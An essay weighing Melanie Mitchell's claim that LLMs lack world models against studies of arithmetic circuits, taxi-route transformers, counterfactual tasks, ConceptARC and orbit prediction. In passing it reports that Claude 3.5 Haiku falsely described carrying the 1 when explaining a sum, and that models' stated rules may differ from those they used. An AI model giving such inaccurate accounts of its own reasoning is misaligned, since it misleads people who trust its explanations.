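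Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a method closer to the one children learn at school. They looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, the tens and the hundreds. In one example, they gave Llama 3 8B the sum 347 + 231, which is 578, but swapped in the activations of the units neurons from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, taking only the last digit from the other sum. Across their addition tests, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high for the 70B model. They found similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, which receives numbers one digit at a time, so the result does not depend on how a model splits up numbers.

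Baeumel and colleagues conclude that LLMs add through "structured, compositional arithmetic processes", not just heuristics. But their main tests left out sums with carrying, where the digits can't be handled independently. The neurons for addition and subtraction also overlapped very little, which would be odd in a system with a single abstract representation of number.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, while another looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1, which it had not done.

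The look-up for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of the volume is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this look-up with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. The rule is narrow, but Haiku applies it in settings that look almost nothing alike, which is a good part of what "abstract" should mean.

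More recent findings are mixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models use narrow rules to compare quantities. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of how LLMs do arithmetic "remains open". Mitchell's sentence is fair to the study by Nikankin and colleagues, but it makes the matter sound more settled than it is.

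### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A city's streets are closer to what most people would call a world than arithmetic is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "east" or "north", and the transformers never received a map. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to simulate traffic, and a third from random routes to the destination.

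All three did very well on ordinary trips, and probes could recover the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. But a high rate of legal moves can be easy to achieve. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 played on a board with 1,000 rows until the board is full. A player who picks one of the seven columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

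They therefore used the same two tests as for OthelloGPT. The first scores, from 0 to 1, how consistently a network allows the same onward moves after two different routes to the same intersection when the destination is also the same. The second adds detours by replacing moves, each with a fixed probability, with random legal ones, and counts how many trips still follow real streets to the destination.

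| Training routes | Same-place score | No detours | 1% chance per move | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Each move had a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 moves, so about a third of the trips would have included at least one detour. Since the share of valid trips fell by 30 points, nearly every trip with a detour must have failed.

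The researchers changed about 1% of the moves and closed no streets, but MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa saying that accuracy drops to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". The article also reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, although the network trained on random routes lost little accuracy until detours were very frequent.

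That network is a difficult case for Mitchell's argument. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted its routes, and the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing above other streets. When they added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes alone don't explain the network's incoherent map. Yet the network handled detours, which shows that an incoherent map need not make a system brittle in the way Mitchell expects. The two networks trained on shortest routes fit her argument much better.

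Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. This is better evidence about LLMs than the taxi-route results, though GPT-4 dates from 2023.

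### Do narrow rules rule out a world model?

Showing that a language model uses many narrow rules doesn't show that it lacks an abstract model, because narrow rules can be the parts from which one is built, as they are for OthelloGPT's board. The rules must fit together well enough to cover the whole range of problems, and in Llama3-8B they mostly do. Its 3,200 addition neurons handle about 90,000 different sums with 97% accuracy, so the neurons can't each be storing the answer to a single sum.

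Arithmetic also has little to do with the causal part of Mitchell's definition. A system could add perfectly without being able to predict what happens when a car honks at a pedestrian, and many good drivers can't subtract 68 from 226 in their heads.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 article in the journal Philosophy of AI, Goldstein and Levinstein address the claim that LLMs merely memorise text and extend it to new questions with shallow heuristics. They reply that memorisation is no obstacle to representation if an internal state represents something just by carrying information about it, but may rule out representation if that requires robust models or reasoning of the kind we attribute to people.

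Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs do more than memorise. Their main example is a network trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. At first it solved every training problem but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that solved the new ones too. The network was small and had only one task, so the example shows that training can produce a general method, but not that an LLM's training does. They also concede that thousands of one-off rules in OthelloGPT may make its behaviour "less psychological".

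Mitchell can accept nearly all of this. In her essay, published before theirs, she already granted that OthelloGPT's activations encode the board. She asks which questions a model can answer, how much work it takes to get the answers, and how well the system adapts to something new. A state can carry information and still fail on all three counts, as the taxi networks did when they encoded the current intersection but got lost after one wrong turn. But this answer also weakens her use of the heuristics studies. If adaptability is what matters, narrow rules found inside a network are only indirect evidence, and the network's behavior in new situations counts for more.

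Mitchell thinks that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics too, but that they can't learn nearly as many specific rules as an LLM can. She guesses that human limits on working memory, processing speed and energy, together with complex and changing surroundings, force people to form more general models. She adds that researchers may have to constrain and challenge machines in similar ways.

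The taxi networks offer some support for the part about surroundings. The network trained on random routes coped far better with detours than the one trained on altered street lengths. The two were the same size, but the first had about three times as many routes to learn from. Less evidence is available about limits on capacity. Nikankin and colleagues consider it unclear whether regularisation, which discourages needless complexity during training, would stop a model from settling on its early, simple rules. Limits can also have the opposite effect, since people who are short of time and memory often use rules of thumb, although they cannot remember millions of them.

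## What evidence would count, and what later tests show

If behaviour in new situations is stronger evidence than the rules inside a network, researchers have to specify which situations matter and what counts as coping with them. Mitchell ends *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* with three questions that begin to address this. She asks what a world model should be able to answer, how easily, and how far it should let the system adapt to novelty.

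Anyone with a chatbot can turn these into a test, though she doesn't do so herself. Imagine three cups in a row, red, green and blue from left to right, with a coin under the red one. Someone swaps the left and middle cups by sliding them, so the coin moves with its cup, then swaps the middle and right cups the same way. The coin is now on the right, under the red cup.

One way to test the first question is to ask where the coin would be if the two swaps had happened in the opposite order (in the middle, still under red). For the second, the tester can give the chatbot a list of 20 or 30 swaps and tell it to answer at once, without written working. A system that tracks the cups as it reads will have the answer when the list ends, while one that only stores the moves will still have to replay them. For the third, the tester can change a rule so that the person lifts the cups instead of sliding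 them. The coin then stays put, so after the original two swaps it is on the left, under the green cup.

One right answer proves little, so a tester would need to ask each version many times, with different colours and orders, and compare the accuracy under the two rules. A chatbot in 2026 will probably do well because the puzzle and its variations are familiar, so a serious version needs a more unusual rule.

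### Changing one rule

In her September 2023 essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell endorsed a test of this kind. For *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues had changed a condition in each of 11 tasks so that the same reasoning would work but memorised patterns would mislead. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks.

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what short programs would print in ordinary Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0, and in an invented version that numbers them from 1. They also asked whether chess openings were legal, first with the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. A third task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where "10" means nine. In each case they told GPT-4 to think step by step, and checked separately that it had understood the new rule.

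| Task | Ordinary rule | Changed rule | Simple check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Python programs | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging chess openings | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so a fair measure of how much skill survived the change is

(changed − guessing) / (ordinary − guessing).

For chess this is 3.6 / 37.8, or about 10%. For Python, where guessing is nearly useless, it is about 34%.

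In the Python test, GPT-4 may have understood the new rule but applied it unreliably. It got about 91% of simple list look-ups right under that rule. If a program needs 11 look-ups and each has a 91% chance of being right, they will all be right only about a third of the time, which would account for nearly the whole drop in its score. This can't explain the chess score, because GPT-4 always identified the starting positions of the knights and bishops correctly.

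GPT-4 could also adapt when given worked examples. A single example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60% to 97%. In base 9, one example raised it only from 39% to 48%, and 16 examples brought it to 88%. Base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is not, so GPT-4 seems to have adapted faster where its training had prepared it better. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and Mitchell quotes this conclusion with approval.

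Mitchell presumes that a Python programmer would easily adapt to counting from 1, but Wu and colleagues didn't test people. She and Martha Lewis did, on a different task, which she describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. The task was to solve letter-string analogies, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Lewis also made versions with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People solved these about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

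These results are too old to show what current systems can do. Wu and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and their tasks have since become public, so even a perfect score today would be weaker evidence than it would have been then.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In her NeurIPS essay, Mitchell sets out six principles for evaluating machines, drawn from psychologists' work with babies and animals. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations with control experiments, vary the test items, investigate the mechanisms behind a machine's answers, distinguish competence from performance, and study failures and negative results. Control experiments and the study of mechanisms matter most when testing for world models, because a shortcut can produce the same answers as a world model.

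Mitchell's example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading faces to tell when to stop tapping. In her July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell described a similar case, in which an AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams. It could still answer when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions contained enough clues.

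Controls can be flawed too, and resolving the problem can take years. A 2007 study reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first study's lead author disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has far too little of this kind of checking and debate.

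Her group's own study of mechanism used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, each about a simple idea such as "inside and outside". A puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with digits standing for the colours. They asked for the rule as well as the new grid. o3 got 77% of the grids right at its best setting, compared with 73% for people.

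In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but relied on arbitrary digits, and it produced a wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the rarest digits, which happened to give the right answer.

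Mitchell reports that the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people. The detailed figures make the gap less certain. The stated rule was wrong or unintended for about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, 19% of those from Claude and 7% of those from people. But another 19% or so of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If the 7% and 19% are both shares of all the people's correct grids, people clearly stated the intended rule for only 74% of those grids, or 91% of the ones with a classifiable rule.

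People also saw colours where the models were given digits, and might have used the digits too if they had seen them. Beger and colleagues accept that this is untested. They reply that others had treated high scores on the same kind of digit puzzles as proof of humanlike abstraction, which the scores alone can't support. This is a fair reply, but it means their study is stronger evidence against trusting the benchmark than against the models.

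The rule a model states may also not be the one it used. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid followed from the stated rule. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it carried the 1 also fitted its answer, so agreement alone doesn't show that the model used the rule. Agreement is more convincing when a strange rule comes with an equally strange grid.

The study also found the opposite error when the models received the puzzles as images, where the scores made them look worse at abstraction than they were. For example, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the right grid only 29% of the time. Models often misjudged the size of the grid.

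### Two stricter proposals

Mitchell's three questions leave a lot to the judgement of whoever asks them. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to leave less to judgement. They require that a simple function can compute a simplified state of the world from a network's activations, and they add conditions that exclude trivial cases.

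A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute z directly from the input. In the cups puzzle, z is the coin's location, which no weighted sum of the words in the list of swaps can give. Some of the geography that researchers have found inside LLMs may not count as learned, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could compute z from the output. If a chatbot has to name the coin's location, its model of that location isn't emergent, because its answer is z. An experimenter would have to look for z while the chatbot did something else, such as continuing a story about the cups. A world model is *causal*, in the weaker of the term's two senses, if z predicts some aspect of the output.

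This definition sensibly leaves out behaviour, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, and few people would call the table a model of the game. Under the definition, a system can have both a world model and heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that a general-purpose system will have at most *local* world models, which operate on only some inputs. If so, the question of whether an LLM has a world model has to be asked separately for each subject. But their definition doesn't address Mitchell's third question, because a network could meet every condition and still fail as soon as a rule changed.

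Vafa and colleagues built their 2025 test around that third question. A learner that sees only a few examples has to fill in the rest somehow, and the way it does so reveals what it takes for granted. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

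F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

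This test could be unfair because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's path around a heavy sun reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force values from every test system in the training data, so that only the effect of distance was left to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, each of which visibly moves the other, and still didn't get Newton's law.

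The network worked like an excellent orrery, and further training did not turn it into a simulator. This is the clearest case so far of the failure Mitchell worries about, in which a network predicts almost perfectly but has learned no underlying model that it can apply to a new question. The result doesn't show that neural networks in general can't do better. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on how such built-in tendencies guide what transformers learn, describes the reason for the original failure as still unclear. LLMs are also harder to test this way because their training text includes the law of gravity.

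### Is a world model enough for understanding?

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even if an LLM passed all these tests, this wouldn't amount to human-level understanding. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, who was Mitchell's doctoral adviser. In it, a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling tests whether a number is prime. The user enters 641 by lining up 641 dominoes, and one domino, on the path that signals a divisor, never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this by saying that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

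They make a similar point about proofs, citing Henri Poincaré's observation that most mathematicians want to know why the steps come in the order they do, not only whether each one is valid.

One reply is that a good world model would include "641 is prime" among its states, and this can be tested. A system that represents primality should be able to predict what will happen with 643 dominoes without simulating them, and should still be right if someone rebuilds the machine with a different layout, whereas a system that only tracks dominoes will have to start again. These tests are Mitchell's second and third questions. Because a system can fail them, Gupta and Pruthi are too quick to argue that if states can be as abstract as we like, any failure can be repaired by adding another state and the theory explains nothing.

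Their objection works better against people who treat a world model as proof of understanding than against Mitchell, who has only called world models "one thing that seems key" to human understanding. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2023 that LLMs understand the world to some extent and cited OthelloGPT as compelling evidence that LLMs build world models. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a philosopher visiting her institute had distinguished 25 types of understanding. She also said that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways on questions about it.

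### The record of 2026

In March 2026, Mitchell told Riley that LLMs didn't yet have the world models they would need. Four months later, in the Quanta Magazine interview, the mathematician Steven Strogatz raised an awkward case. An AI system had recently solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős had left open. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution joined two parts of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried before. Strogatz said mathematicians would consider this an aesthetic high point if a person had done it.

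Even one such result counts against any forecast that systems built from heuristics can't reach new results. Either the model has abstract representations of mathematics, or a huge collection of heuristics can go much further than "brittle" suggests. Mitchell had left room for the second possibility in the PNAS paper's third question. She called the solution "creative" because it brought two unexpected things together and worked. But she agreed with Strogatz that a system that knows all the earlier work and can search for a great many connections may occasionally get lucky. The case reminded her of EURISKO, an early program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to find the few that were worth keeping. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried first.

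That question matters because a driver's model of the street has to work nearly every time, whereas a proof has to succeed only once and a computer can check it. Small error rates also add up. If a system gets 97% of questions right and its errors occur at random, it will get five in a row right only 86% of the time.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reliability in *ConceptARC at Scale*. The team, which includes members of Mitchell's institute, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them in text form to models that anyone can download. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles if its successes were scattered at random, and on 63% if it always got either every grid in a puzzle right or none. The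 result lies in between, as one would expect from a system that often has a rule that works in most cases but not all.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activations even when their rules and scenes differed a lot. They take this as a sign of stable abstractions, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that every rule is tied to one narrow setting. The activations grouped the puzzles much less by the concepts the puzzles were about, such as "inside and outside".

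### Can anything be new to a system trained on everything?

Strogatz also reminded Mitchell that five years earlier she had said AI systems couldn't transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training. She answered that LLMs learn from everything, so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. She no longer knew how to talk about transfer in that case, "especially in a field like math".

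This makes her third question harder to test, because successes are harder to interpret than failures. If a system fails after a small change, the failure counts against it whatever was in its training data. If it succeeds, a sceptic can always suggest that the training data included something similar. Sometimes that is true. In 2023 Horace He, whom *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes as an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten programming problems from before its 2021 training cutoff and none of ten from after it. But if no success could ever remove the suspicion, then no evidence could overturn the view that LLMs lack world models.

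Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty. They can train their own networks, as in the Othello and orbit studies, so that they know exactly what the data contained. They can generate puzzles after a model's training has ended, although the operations in them will still be familiar. Open conjectures are a strong test of whether a system can produce something new, because there was no proof to memorise, even if the training data covered every technique in the system's proof. To test adaptation, researchers can invent a rule and count how many examples a system needs to master it, as Wu and colleagues did with base 9, and then give people the same task. If Mitchell specified the rule and the number of examples in advance, a good result would have to count in the system's favour.
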